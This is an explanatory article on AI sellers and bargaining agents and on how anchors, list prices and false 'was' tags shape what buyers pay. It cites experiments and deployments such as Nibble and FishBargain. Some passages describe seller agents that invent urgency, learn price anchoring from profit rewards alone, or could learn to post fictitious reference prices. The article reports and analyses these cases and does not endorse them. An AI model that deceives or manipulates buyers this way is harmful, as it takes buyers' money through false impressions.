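# AI sellers that exploit buyers' fairness intuitions and reference points

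## What is an AI seller, and what can it exploit in a buyer?

An AI seller is software that sets prices, recommends products or bargains on a seller's behalf. Some AI sellers only set prices, as an airline's fare system does. Others use a language model, an AI system trained on text that can hold a conversation, to answer shoppers' questions or haggle. Buyers seldom know exactly how much a product is worth to them, so they judge its price by comparing it with the list price, what they paid last time, the first number anyone mentioned, or what they think a seller may fairly charge. A seller who can change what buyers compare the price with can often charge more for the same goods. Shopkeepers have tried to do this for centuries, but software can do it with millions of buyers and record what worked.

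### How a price divides the gain

Suppose the owner of a used camera would accept no less than $300 and a buyer would pay no more than $500. These limits are their reservation prices. Any price from $300 to $500 leaves both at least as well off as no sale, so this is the range of possible agreement. If the buyer's limit were $250, the range would be empty and the two would do best not to trade.

The gain from a trade is its surplus. At a price of *p* dollars, the buyer's surplus is 500 − *p* and the seller's is *p* − 300, which always add up to $200. Once a sale is certain, haggling only divides that $200. At $400 each side gets $100; at $450 the seller gets $150 and the buyer $50. *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, a study of language models as negotiators, likewise reduces the outcome to whether a deal closes and, if so, at what price.

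Neither side can see the other's limit. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the seller's job as staying above its own minimum price, inferring from the buyer's signals how much the buyer would pay, and still closing the deal. A buyer who mentions having hunted for the camera for months has revealed something about their $500 limit. A seller who then holds out for $450 is bargaining hard, but a buyer who pays it is still $50 better off than without the camera.

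In textbook theory, a buyer cares only about surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to them and what they pay. Schrager (2026) explains in *AI is bringing haggling back to holiday shopping* that, to an economist, a price is acceptable if it is no higher than the value you put on the product, regardless of what other people pay. Schrager concedes that real shoppers find it galling when someone else paid less.

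The standard explanation for such reactions comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and a loss affects them more than a gain of equal size, a tendency called loss aversion. Suppose the camera buyer expected to pay $400 and losses count double. Paying $350 then feels like a $50 gain, while paying $450 feels like a $50 loss, which weighs as much as a $100 gain. If a $480 price tag had raised the buyer's expectation to that amount before negotiations began, paying $450 would feel like a $30 gain instead.

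| Price paid | Buyer's surplus | Seller's surplus | How it feels if the buyer expected $400 | How it feels if the buyer expected $480 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $350 | $150 | $50 | +50 | +130 |
| $400 | $100 | $100 | 0 | +80 |
| $450 | $50 | $150 | −100 | +30 |

At $450 the buyer's surplus is $50 in both cases, but the purchase goes from feeling like a painful loss to feeling like a small gain, even though the seller has given up nothing. The seller can move the reference point in this way with an opening offer, a reference price on the label, or an appeal to fairness. An opening offer that does this is called an anchor, a number seen early that pulls later judgements towards it.

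### Three kinds of AI seller

A pricing algorithm chooses prices from data, often by learning which prices earned most, and doesn't need to talk to the buyer. Ride-hailing fares and holiday flights already rise with demand, and Schrager expects AI to tailor prices further, using what it learns about each shopper, such as an expensive ZIP code. A camera shop with such a system might find that one group of customers still buys at $480 and another stops buying at $380. There is a respectable case for letting the system charge the two groups different prices. When airlines charged separately for seats and bags, they could lower the basic fare, and more people flew.

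A conversational shopping assistant finds and recommends products, usually at prices that someone else has set. These assistants spread quickly in 2025 and 2026. eBay announced one in May 2025 (Marioni, 2025, *eBay unveils AI agent aimed at helping shoppers unearth hidden ‘treasures’*). In May 2026, the British fashion retailer ASOS put a "Stylist" inside ChatGPT, where shoppers in the UK and US can browse before paying on ASOS's own site (Rydzek, 2026, *ASOS launches AI Stylist on ChatGPT for instant outfit discovery*). Walmart and merchants on the BigCommerce platform want these conversations to happen on their own sites, to keep customers and increase sales (PYMNTS, 2026, *BigCommerce and Firmly Hand Every Merchant a Walmart-Style AI Agent*). In a National Retail Federation survey, 49% of consumers planned to use AI for their 2026 holiday purchases (Bennett, 2026, *Retail chief calls AI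 ‘magic’ as shoppers turn to chatbots*).

A chatbot that talks about cameras is an AI seller only if it works for a shop. A retailer's app inside ChatGPT does, but ChatGPT on its own does not, even when someone asks it which camera to buy. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) centers on this difference between advising a buyer and doing a sales representative's job. It takes for granted that models can write persuasive text and asks whether a model with real power to act can reliably run a sales process that suits the buyer.

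A bargaining agent exchanges offers with the other side until they agree or give up. It can be used in a narrower range of sales, because most online purchases have a fixed price. According to Practical Ecommerce, the exceptions are offers on eBay, Facebook Marketplace and Craigslist, and wholesale purchases.

The best-known consumer example is Nibble, a chatbot from a British start-up of the same name. *To get a discount from this mattress company, you have to negotiate* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) describes a London software engineer who offered £500 for a £940 mattress, was politely refused, and then haggled the price down to £870. Nibble took 2% of each sale and had more than 200 sellers as clients at the time. ASOS tried the chatbot on a clearance site in July 2024 (Retail Technology Innovation Hub, *AI negotiation platform Nibble notches up a milestone*) and then on its stock of the River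 Island brand (Mintel, *Asos introduces AI chatbot for shoppers to haggle prices*, 2024). The fashion retailer Oh Polly followed in 2025, and one customer there haggled a dress down from a sale price of £88 to £76 (Retail Technology Innovation Hub, *The price isn't right*).

Nibble is still in business. According to the eCommerce Expo programme for September 2026, it handles more than 100,000 negotiations a month. That is the company's own figure, and it includes procurement as well as retail. It is less clear whether ASOS still uses Nibble. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) lists ASOS among the real deployments, but the reference it cites for this dates from 2024.

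On Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace in China, the sellers are private individuals who often miss messages or bargain badly. Kong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *FishBargain*, built an agent to bargain for them, with the stated goal of selling at the highest possible price, and thousands of sellers tried it. In the developers' tests it closed 69% of negotiations, against 55% for a plain language model. Its average sale price was about 15% of the way from the seller's floor to the list price, up from 5%, so buyers still kept most of the range. (The paper describes a higher figure as better for the buyer, but under its formula a higher figure is better for the seller.) For the camera, with a list price of $500, the agent would sell at about $331 instead of $310.

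The latest first-hand account of this type of agent is *Evaluating Multi-Turn Bargain Skills in LLM-Based Seller Agents* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2025), by a group that includes Alibaba staff. It describes owners who hand their items over to the agent, which then haggles with human buyers. The group also tested how well nine models from that year could identify what a buyer wanted at each turn from a menu of twenty options. The best combined score for precision and recall was only 55%. It is unclear whether the agent still runs on Xianyu in the same form in 2026. Buyers there may soon have AI help too. Deng (2026), in *AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, registered a field experiment with 2,000 approaches to real Xianyu sellers, half of them with messages that an AI drafted for the buyer.

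Walmart often appears in the same lists, although its AI negotiates as the buyer. Walmart uses software from Pactum to negotiate with suppliers whose contracts are too small to occupy a human team, which Fortune (2021) described as the "long tail". Pactum put Walmart's average saving at 3%, in talks with 2,000 suppliers at once, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. The system was still running at scale in July 2026, when Procurement Magazine (2026) also named Otto, Coupang and Honeywell as users. This is good evidence that firms trust software to bargain over real money, but it doesn't show how software treats shoppers.

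### Prompts and rewards

A company can shape a language model's behavior through what it writes in the prompt and how it trains the model.

A prompt is text that the operator places before the conversation and that the buyer normally doesn't see. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had models haggle over real products and gave each a prompt with four parts. A rough version for the camera's seller would give the product's features, list price and $300 floor as background, and set the goal of earning as much as possible. The constraint would be never to agree to less than $300, and the guidelines would cover manners and secrecy, such as not disclosing the floor. The same model plays the buyer when given a different prompt.

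Small changes to the prompt, such as asking for more patience, cost the operator nothing and matter a great deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, simulated supply-chain bargaining and found that the patience the prompt asked for was the strongest single influence on who got the surplus, accounting for 90% of the explained variance.

Prompts can also include sales tactics. FishBargain's software attaches a randomly chosen "language skill" to each reply, from a list that Kong and colleagues derived from real negotiations. The list includes comparing the item with others on the market, emotional appeals, and "create urgency", a reminder that the item may soon sell out or rise in price. Because the choice is random, the reminder may appear even when no other buyer is interested. A separate routine sets the counter-offer by drawing a number between a lower and an upper bound,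 and the language model only puts it into words.

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then have it produce many responses, score them, and adjust its internal numbers so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores are based on which answers people prefer. Liu and colleagues argue that this training makes ordinary models poor sellers, because people tend to prefer agreeable answers and an agreeable seller concedes too soon.

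The seller is trained on calculated profit instead of human preference. It faces several simulated buyers in separate private chats, each with a hidden budget, and has too few messages to bargain fully with all of them. After a sale, a program computes the profit and uses it as the reward, with a penalty for selling below the floor price. A camera sold at $450 would score 150 and one sold at $350 would score 50, so over many rounds the model shifts towards whatever it did in the $450 sales. The trained seller learned to probe buyers for their budgets and to use price anchoring. Because the reward depends on profit and not on how the seller made the sale, an accurate description of the lens and an invented second buyer earn the same reward if both lead to a $450 sale, unless the developer adds a penalty for deceit.

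### What the buyer stands to lose

The most obvious harm to the buyer is a higher price. If a tactic raises the camera's price from $400 to $450, the buyer pays the seller $50 more but still gains from the trade. The buyer loses from the trade only if the price exceeds their reservation price, as $520 would. Using an AI agent to buy doesn't guarantee protection, because in simulations by Zhu and colleagues, such agents sometimes exceeded the user's budget or paid more than the retail price.

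Buying the wrong thing can cost far more than overpaying for the right one. A camera that does not fit the buyer's lenses is a poor purchase at $350, however good the discount, and the loss is not limited to the range over which the price was negotiated. This is the main danger with shopping assistants, which influence what people buy more than what they pay for it. Haggling may also encourage poor purchases. The sustainability campaigner Brett Staniland told Hello! that ASOS's use of Nibble would turn shopping into a game and lead to impulsive purchases of things people "didn't even want in the first place". His claim is plausible, but it is a critic's prediction and not a measurement.

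An AI seller can also leave buyers content with a bad deal. Nibble's founders told Quiroz-Gutierrez that customers are more inclined to buy expensive items because they are getting a deal, even when the discount is small. That pleasure is harmless if the discount is real, but if the seller made up the camera's $480 tag, the buyer who pays $450 is happy about a saving that never existed. This harm won't show up in complaints, returns or satisfaction surveys. Nibble advertises that 85% of people prefer negotiating with its AI, and about 75% of Walmart's suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human, but neither figure measures whether those people got a good price.

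### Does it work, and does the AI do it unprompted?

Whether a tactic works on people and whether an AI adopts it without instructions are separate questions, but evidence on one is often presented as evidence on the other. Testing a tactic's effect on people requires human subjects with something at stake. Fu and colleagues, for example, had participants take turns making offers with either another person or a GPT-based agent to divide 100 points, and converted the points from one round into yen. To find out whether an AI adopts the tactic on its own, researchers need to give a model a goal, without telling it to use the tactic, and record what it does.

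Whether a model adopts a tactic on its own and whether the tactic works on buyers are separate questions. A shop could write an effective false deadline into the prompt of an obedient model; buyers would lose money, and the shop would be at fault. A model could also invent deadlines that no buyer heeds. FishBargain's designers supplied its urgency messages, so those messages aren't evidence of what a model would choose. In the work of Liu and colleagues, anchoring arose from reward alone, but the buyers who paid more were simulated. Experiments on people are needed to find out how far they would follow the same anchor.

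## How do opening offers change what buyers pay?

Buyers follow anchors, and psychologists have been measuring how far since the 1970s. Some of their best-known experiments used irrelevant numbers, such as the result of spinning a wheel. Others used an asking price or a first offer, which a sensible buyer might take seriously. The evidence on first offers, which are the anchors sellers actually use, has held up much better than the evidence on irrelevant numbers.

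### Measuring the pull of a number

In a classic demonstration from *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number it landed on. They then asked people to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

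Researchers compare such effects with the anchoring index, which Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed in 1995. It is the change in the median answer divided by the change in the anchor:

*index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)*

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 0.36. An index of 0 means people ignored the anchor, and an index of 1 means their answers moved as far as the anchor did.

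In the used camera example, the seller would accept $300 and the buyer would pay up to $500. Suppose the buyer would counter an opening offer of $460 with $340, and that the index is 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the seller opens at $600 instead, the anchor rises by $140 and the counteroffer rises by 0.3 × $140, or $42. The buyer now counters at $382, although the camera and both sides' limits are the same.

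If the buyer and seller split the difference after the counteroffer, the price rises from $400 to $491, which leaves the buyer $9 of surplus. Only $21 of that $91 increase comes from the buyer's higher counteroffer. The other $70 comes from the seller's opening offer, which rose by $140 and so raised the midpoint by half as much. A buyer who ignored the anchor completely, countered at $340 and then agreed to meet in the middle would still pay $470. An inflated opening offer can therefore cost buyers money even when it doesn't affect their judgment.

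### Why the first number sticks

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust. *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes this as one of three mental shortcuts that usually work well but produce predictable errors. In the standard version of the theory, the camera buyer starts at $600 and moves down until a number seems plausible, which is at the top of the plausible range. The theory holds that people stop too soon because adjusting takes effort. However, *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people move steadily away from an anchor in one direction. Anchoring also disappeared in two of its studies, where people answered on a visual scale or chose between two options. It recommends discarding the current version of the theory, but not the whole idea of adjustment.

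A rival explanation, which psychologists call selective accessibility, is that a high number brings to mind facts that would justify it. *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, by the psychologist Adam Galinsky in HBS Working Knowledge, describes estate agents who, after seeing a high list price, noticed a house's spacious rooms and new roof and overlooked its small yard. Mechanics who saw a low figure for a car focused on its worn belts rather than its low mileage. A $600 opening would make the camera buyer think of the sharp lens, and a $350 opening of the scratched body.

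Following an anchor may also be reasonable. Someone who has no idea what used cameras cost learns something from a shop that asks $600, because shops usually know their market. A high opening offer may also suggest that the seller has other buyers waiting and doesn't need this one. These conclusions are reasonable when the offer is honest, but they can mislead the buyer when the seller chose the number for its effect.

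In *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues (2025) tested eight explanations for the effect of opening offers at once. They had 1,052 Americans play the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant and told them to pay no more than $25 million. The seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million and refused anything lower. Buyers could make up to four counteroffers, then answered questions about their thinking. Higher openings led to higher counteroffers, partly because a buyer offered the plant for $21 million has no reason to counter with $23 million.

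Buyers' questionnaire answers fit neither of the two classic theories. Buyers who thought more about the plant's strengths did offer more, but high openings made them think about those strengths less. They also felt that they had moved further from the seller's number, rather than stopped short. The best predictor of a buyer's final counteroffer was how powerful the seller seemed. It accounted for 44% of the variation that all the measured explanations covered together, but only 12% in a second experiment, which had 1,069 people and a more complicated sale of a café. The mechanism remains unsettled, because people may not be able to report accurately how anchoring affected them, and they answered only after the haggling was over. An AI seller can still learn from past sales which openings work, even without an explanation of why they do.

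### Meaningless numbers

The claim that a random number can anchor what people are willing to pay rests largely on *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003). The researchers showed 55 MBA students six products with an average retail price of about $70, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price and said whether they would buy each product at that price. Then they stated the most they would pay for each one. A random draw could turn either answer into a real purchase, so students had good reason to answer honestly.

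The students whose numbers fell in the lowest fifth would pay $16 on average for the keyboard, while those in the top fifth would pay $56. Depending on the product, students with above-median numbers offered 57% to 107% more than the rest. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, so they knew which was worth more but had little idea what either was worth in dollars. Ariely and his coauthors concluded that a person's first valuation can be close to arbitrary, and that people then fit later valuations to it, so the whole set looks deliberate.

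Some students may have partly remembered what keyboards sell for, so the next experiment used something that nobody buys. The researchers played 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream to 132 people through headphones. They asked some people if they would listen again for 10 cents, and asked the others about 50 cents. Each person then gave the smallest payment they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, and did this nine times. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60 cents, which gives an index of about 0.49 using averages instead of medians.

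Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna and found a much weaker effect. Average demands were 20 cents after the low anchor and 25 cents after the high one, an index of 0.14, and the difference could easily have arisen by chance. These averages capped extreme answers at about a dollar, as the original study had done. Without the cap, both were 28 cents. Maniadis and his coauthors warned against reading too much into one small experiment, and they could not compare the two studies in detail because the original data had been lost.

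Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argued that even this cautious reading went too far, because the replication was too noisy to tell a sizable effect from none. Nearly half the students' demands were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to pull them down. Simonsohn also repeats the social security exercise with his own students every year, and it worked again in 2013, when the item was a ticket to see Jerry Seinfeld.

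The wider evidence partly supports both sides. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, noted that anchoring replicates well for factual estimates but inconsistently for what people will pay. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) combined 53 studies of willingness to pay or accept and found a moderate effect overall, which was smaller when the anchor was random. The largest review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 results on all kinds of judgments. High-anchor and low-anchor answers differed by an average of 0.83 standard deviations, and the gap remained large after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But the effect shrank or disappeared when the anchor was a random number or when participants had money at stake. The social security experiment had both a random anchor and money at stake, so its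 threefold differences are a poor guide to what a seller could achieve with an irrelevant number.

### Asking prices and first offers

Anchors that are relevant to the price have a more dependable effect. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale sent students and professional estate agents to look round a house in Tucson, Arizona. Everyone received the same information, including recent sales nearby, but with different list prices. Agents who saw a list price of $65,900 valued the house at about $67,800, and those who saw $83,900 valued it at about $75,200. The gap between the agents' valuations was 41% of the gap between the list prices, against 48% for the students, so experience offered little protection. Few of the agents named the list price as one of their main considerations. The study was small, but it tested professionals on a real house, with plenty of other evidence of its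 value.

| Experiment | Answer after low anchor | Answer after high anchor | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel and UN membership | 25% (anchor 10) | 45% (anchor 65) | 0.36 |
| Noise, Ariely and colleagues | 40¢ (anchor 10¢) | 60¢ (anchor 50¢) | 0.49 |
| Noise, Maniadis and colleagues | 20¢ (anchor 10¢) | 25¢ (anchor 50¢) | 0.14 |
| House, estate agents | $67,800 (list price $65,900) | $75,200 (list price $83,900) | 0.41 |

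The first row uses medians and the others use averages.

In three negotiation experiments, Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001), in *First offers as anchors*, found that whichever side made the first offer, buyer or seller, got the better deal. The amount of that offer also strongly predicted the final price. Negotiation courses drew on such findings to advise people to go first and make an ambitious offer.

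The evidence for opening ambitiously is stronger than the evidence for going first. Petrowsky and colleagues combined 374 results from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. People who went first did better by 0.42 standard deviations on average, but correcting for publication bias cut that to somewhere between 0.32 and slightly below zero, so going first may bring no advantage in itself. Opening ambitiously instead of moderately had a much larger effect, of 1.14 standard deviations. Correction reduced this to 0.32 or 0.56, and the second estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. But the team's two new preregistered experiments again found that higher opening offers drew higher counteroffers.

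Of these 374 results, 366 come from laboratory experiments, classroom exercises or written scenarios. The best check against real transactions is *Understanding the first-offer conundrum* (Schweinsberg, Petrowsky and colleagues, 2023), which covers 26 million eBay negotiations in which the seller posts an asking price and the buyer replies with an offer. Lower offers were associated with lower final prices but also with more failed negotiations. The researchers estimated that the best compromise for a typical buyer was to offer about 80% of the asking price.

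Final prices on eBay were closer to the buyer's first offer than to the seller's asking price, according to *Study reveals ideal first offer* (2023), the business school ESMT's summary of the research. Many people assume instead that the two sides meet halfway. If the camera sale followed the eBay pattern, an opening of $600 and a counteroffer of $382 would lead to a price below the midpoint of $491. We can't tell from the data how much of this is anchoring, because eBay buyers choose their own offers. A buyer who spots a scratch in the photographs will offer less and pay less, whether or not the offer anchors anyone.

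The research provides good evidence that an ambitious but relevant opening offer raises the price in a simple haggle, and much weaker evidence that an arbitrary number does. The opening offers in these experiments came from people or from scripts playing people, and buyers may defer either more or less to a number from an algorithm.

### When a high opening backfires

In the studies that Petrowsky and colleagues combined, ambitious opening offers also led to more failed negotiations and left the other side less satisfied. Both effects were about 0.4 standard deviations. Only seven studies measured failed negotiations, but both effects largely remained after correction for publication bias. In the team's own experiments, anger at the offer was the best predictor of whether buyers expected the negotiation to fail.

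For a seller that cares only about profit, this risk is often worth taking. Suppose that a $460 opening always sells the camera for $400, which is $100 above the seller's minimum, and that a $600 opening earns the seller $191 above its minimum when the buyer stays. The higher opening is more profitable if at least 53 of every 100 buyers stay. If 60 stay, the seller's gain from 100 cameras rises from $10,000 to $11,460, while the buyers' combined surplus falls from $10,000 to $540. The buyers lose $9,460 but the seller gains only $1,460, because 40 worthwhile sales never happen.

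The calculation leaves out future dealings with the same buyer. *Winning a battle but losing the war* argues that aggressive anchoring may bring short-term gains but long-term losses, because it breeds resentment and damages the negotiator's reputation. A clothing shop that depends on returning customers has much more reason to care about those losses than an agent selling one second-hand camera for a stranger. Researchers know little about how large the long-term losses are, since 357 of the 374 results came from one-off encounters.

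Sellers can also lose money by opening too low. If the camera's owner asks $420 and the buyer was about to offer $450, the owner loses at least $30. Columbia Business School reports Galinsky's advice that negotiators should know what the market, the other side and they themselves think the item is worth before they make the first offer. A private owner rarely knows all three. A company with records of past sales and of each shopper's browsing has a good estimate of the market's valuation and some evidence of the shopper's, so its AI seller can open high with less risk of asking too much.

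Opening offers matter less when buyers and sellers negotiate over more than price. In a meta-analysis by Petrowsky and colleagues, first offers had an average effect of 1.17 standard deviations when price was the only issue and 0.71 when there were three or more issues. Most consumer haggling, including haggling with chatbots, is about price alone.

### What weakens an anchor

The best-tested defense is to think about the other side's position. Galinsky and Mussweiler found that first offers lost their advantage when the recipient focused on information inconsistent with the offer. It helped to think about what the other side would do if the talks failed, the worst price it would accept, or one's own ideal price. The camera buyer facing a $600 opening might consider what a dealer would pay the owner for the camera. If that is about $300, a counteroffer of $340 no longer seems insulting.

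Buyers can also look up what similar cameras have sold for and choose a counteroffer before they see the seller's price. This keeps the opening offer from anchoring their counteroffer, but an inflated opening still raises the midpoint between the two, so buyers should also refuse to split the difference. Having an AI haggle for them may not solve the problem, because anchors can influence language models too.

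Nobody can yet tell with any confidence which buyers are easiest to anchor and so most need protection. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, examined more than 50,000 estimates and found that existing tests don't measure a person's susceptibility consistently. This makes it harder for sellers to target the most susceptible buyers, but a seller can still tailor its opening offer to each shopper if it can make a good guess at the shopper's budget.

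## How do list prices and past prices shape what seems a good deal?

Most shops don't haggle, so they make no opening offer, but they can show a higher number next to the price, such as "was $480" or "list price $600". Buyers also remember earlier prices, mainly what they paid last time. Either can become a reference price, the price a buyer treats as normal. Unlike an anchor, a reference price works by changing how good the deal feels, though the same price tag can act as both.

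### What a bargain is worth

The standard account comes from the economist Richard Thaler. In *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice* (1985), he proposed that buyers care about the deal as well as the product. Acquisition utility comes from getting something worth more than its price. Transaction utility is the pleasure of paying less than the reference price, or the displeasure of paying more. Martin, in a summary of the theory, calls the benchmark a "reference or fair price", so it need not be a price that anyone has ever charged. A simple version is:

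*worth of the purchase = (v − p) + w × (r − p)*

Here *v* is the product's value to the buyer, *p* its price and *r* the reference price. The weight *w* is how much the buyer cares about the deal, and loss aversion makes *w* larger when *p* is above *r*.

Suppose the used camera is worth $500 to the buyer, and *w* is 1 for gains and 2 for losses. A buyer who expected to pay $400 will pay at most about $433. At $450, the displeasure of overpaying outweighs the $50 of surplus, so the buyer rejects a worthwhile trade. If a tag raises the reference price to $480, the buyer will pay up to about $487. If it raises the reference price to $600, the limit is $550, $50 more than the camera is worth to them. The buyer's reservation price therefore depends on the tag as well as on the camera's value to them.

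Huang (2018), in *Thrill of the Deal*, asks whether people value the terms of a transaction separately from the good, and whether this can cost them money. It can in the formula, where the buyer with the $600 reference price may pay $550 for a $500 camera. The experimental evidence that reference prices matter is stronger than the evidence that they lead buyers into losses like this one.

### Beer, soda and candy

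Thaler asked regular beer drinkers in an executive training program to imagine lying on a beach on a hot day. A friend offers to fetch a bottle of their favorite beer from the only place nearby that sells it. For one group this was a fancy resort hotel, and for the other a small, run-down grocery store. The Decision Lab's *Why do we think less about some purchases than others?* explains that the friend asks for a price limit and will buy the beer only if it costs no more than that. A low limit can't make the beer cheaper, so it only raises the risk of going without.

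The beer and the beach are the same in both cases, so someone who cared only about the beer would be willing to pay the same maximum price. Weaver and Frederick, in *A Reference Price Theory of the Endowment Effect*, report average limits of $2.65 for the hotel and $1.50 for the grocery store. Thaler attributes the difference to people expecting a hotel to charge more, which makes a high price there feel less like a bad deal.

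Li and Feldman, in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, repeated the study online with 508 Americans, using soda because some of them might not drink beer. It was a registered replication, so reviewers approved the plan before any data were collected. On average, participants would pay up to $7.09 at the hotel and $4.17 at the grocery store. The gap was only 0.20 standard deviations because a few people gave very high answers. Without eight extreme answers, the averages were $5.56 and $3.67, and the gap was 0.55 standard deviations. Both analyses support Thaler, though the second was exploratory. Participants in both this study and Thaler's only imagined buying a drink.

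The same project tested 16 other problems from Thaler's work on mental accounting, the habit of sorting money into mental budgets. *Mental accounting under the microscope* (Chambers, 2025) counts 11 of the 17 problems as supported, three as mixed and three as unsupported. *The Robustness of Mental Accounting Across 21 Countries* (Priolo, Stablum and colleagues, 2026) tested effects of this kind on 5,589 people and replicated 133 of 147 results, although the effects may be weaker in lower-income countries.

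One of the failures concerned bargains. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman found that 68% of people would make a 20-minute trip to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but only 29% would do so when the calculator cost $125. The saving is the same, but it looks bigger next to a small price. In Li and Feldman's version, only 11% and 7% would go, respectively, a difference that could have arisen by chance. One reviewer, Barnabas Szaszi, found it plausible that the trip now costs more than $5. If so, the result is weak evidence about reference prices, but it illustrates how a practical cost can outweigh their effect.

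Experiments with real money have given Thaler's theory less support on the buyers' side. Weaver and Frederick offered 70 people a box of their favorite candy after truthfully mentioning either that a local movie theater charged $4.00 for it or that a Target store charged $1.49. Each person named the most they would pay and, as in the social security experiment, a random draw could make the purchase real. The average bids were $1.54 after the theater's price and $1.20 after Target's, a difference too small to rule out chance. For mechanical pencils, 78 buyers bid an average of 68 cents when the sticker price was $2.29 and 92 cents when it was 79 cents. This difference could also have been chance, but it was the opposite of what a seller would want from a high sticker price.

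People who already owned the candy reacted much more strongly, asking $2.88 for it after hearing the theater's price and $1.58 after hearing Target's. Weaver and Frederick conclude that people dislike bad deals much more than they enjoy good ones. In their view, a reference price below the product's value reduces what buyers will pay, while one above it does little to increase it. In a third experiment, buyers bid less for a lottery ticket when the instructions stressed that it would probably be worth nothing, but stressing the top prize did not raise bids in the same way.

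If they are right, a $480 tag could raise the camera buyer's limit from $433 to nearly $500, but a $600 tag could not raise it to $550. A false reference price would then reduce buyers' surplus without leaving them worse off than if they had bought nothing. But the experiments were too small to rule out a moderate effect on buyers, and none presented the price as a discount.

### Remembered and displayed references

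A remembered reference price comes from the buyer's own experience. Someone who buys coffee every week has a fair idea of what it costs, and a change in the price gradually changes that idea. Marketing models usually describe this with a weighted average:

*tomorrow's reference = a × today's reference + (1 − a) × today's price*

The number *a* lies between 0 and 1, and is higher when buyers adjust their reference price more slowly. If the reference price is $50 and the current price is $40, the next reference price is $45 when *a* is 0.5 and $49 when *a* is 0.9. The rule is a simplification, because people also remember prices by shop and by occasion, and may forget them.

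A displayed reference price is a price the seller supplies for comparison, such as a crossed-out price or a manufacturer's list price. It can immediately replace a buyer's weak memory of past prices, so it is most useful for goods that people rarely buy. A language model can supply one in conversation by mentioning what a camera "usually sells for".

Sellers can also change what buyers compare a price with, without mentioning an earlier price. Li and Feldman described a music streaming membership to some people as costing "merely 27 cents a day" and to others as $100 a year, which is almost the same amount. The first group rated its attractiveness at 45 out of 100 on average and the second at 26. The daily figure is easy to compare with small change. A third group saw both descriptions together, which narrowed the gap, but still rated the daily one higher, by 45 to 36.

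### What a false tag earns

Suppose a shop sells a downloadable photography course, which costs nothing to copy. A hundred people are interested, and what the course is worth to them is spread evenly from $0 to $100. If they cared only about the course, 100 − *p* of them would buy it at a price of *p* dollars. The shop would earn the most by charging $50, which would sell 50 copies and bring in $2,500.

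Now suppose they also care about the deal, with a weight of 1. The number of buyers becomes:

*100 − p + (r − p)*

If buyers remember that the course used to cost $50, 150 − 2*p* of them buy at a price of *p* dollars, and the shop's profit is *p* × (150 − 2*p*). Profit is highest at $37.50, when 75 people buy and the shop earns $2,812.50. If the shop adds a "was $80" tag, although it never charged $80, and everyone believes it, 180 − 2*p* people buy. Profit is then highest at $45, when 90 people buy and the shop earns $4,050.

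| What buyers compare the price with | Best price | Copies sold | Shop's profit | Buyers' combined surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50.00 | 50 | $2,500.00 | $1,250 |
| A genuine past price of $50 | $37.50 | 75 | $2,812.50 | $1,875 |
| A false "was $80" tag | $45.00 | 90 | $4,050.00 | $900 |

The last column counts only what the course is worth to its buyers minus what they pay, leaving out the pleasure of the deal. The false tag raises the shop's profit by $1,237.50 and cuts the buyers' surplus by $975. It raises both the price and the number of sales, which an ordinary price increase would not do. With the tag, 35 of the 90 buyers pay more for the course than it is worth to them.

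These results depend heavily on how much people enjoy a bargain, so Weaver and Frederick's doubts about that enjoyment matter a lot. If buyers gave the deal a weight of 0.2 instead of 1, the false tag would add only about $280 to the shop's profit.

When the reference price is honest, the same sensitivity keeps prices down. Suppose the shop has been charging $50 and raises the price to $60. If buyers didn't care about the old price, 40 would buy and revenue would be $2,400, only slightly less than before. Because they do care, sales fall to 30 and revenue to $1,800. If they give losses double weight, sales fall to 20 and revenue to $1,200. Buyers who resent paying more than usual therefore discourage price increases, which protects other buyers too.

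Honest discounts also cost the shop money later, because each week's price affects the next week's reference price. Suppose *a* is 0.5 and the shop always charges whatever price earns the most that week. In the first week it cuts the price to $37.50 and earns $2,812.50. The reference price then falls to $43.75, and to about $39.84 the week after. By the third week the shop earns about $2,445, less than the $2,500 it could have made by staying at $50. The price eventually settles at $33.33, with a weekly profit of about $2,222.

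A false tag breaks this link between past prices and the reference price. As long as new shoppers believe the course used to be $80, the shop can hold its "sale" every week without lowering their reference price. Regular customers may notice that the price never changes, so the trick should work better for things people rarely buy, such as mattresses and cameras, than for milk. An AI seller that controls both the price and the tag could learn this tactic by trial and error, even if nobody told it about reference prices.

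### Fictitious discounts in real shops

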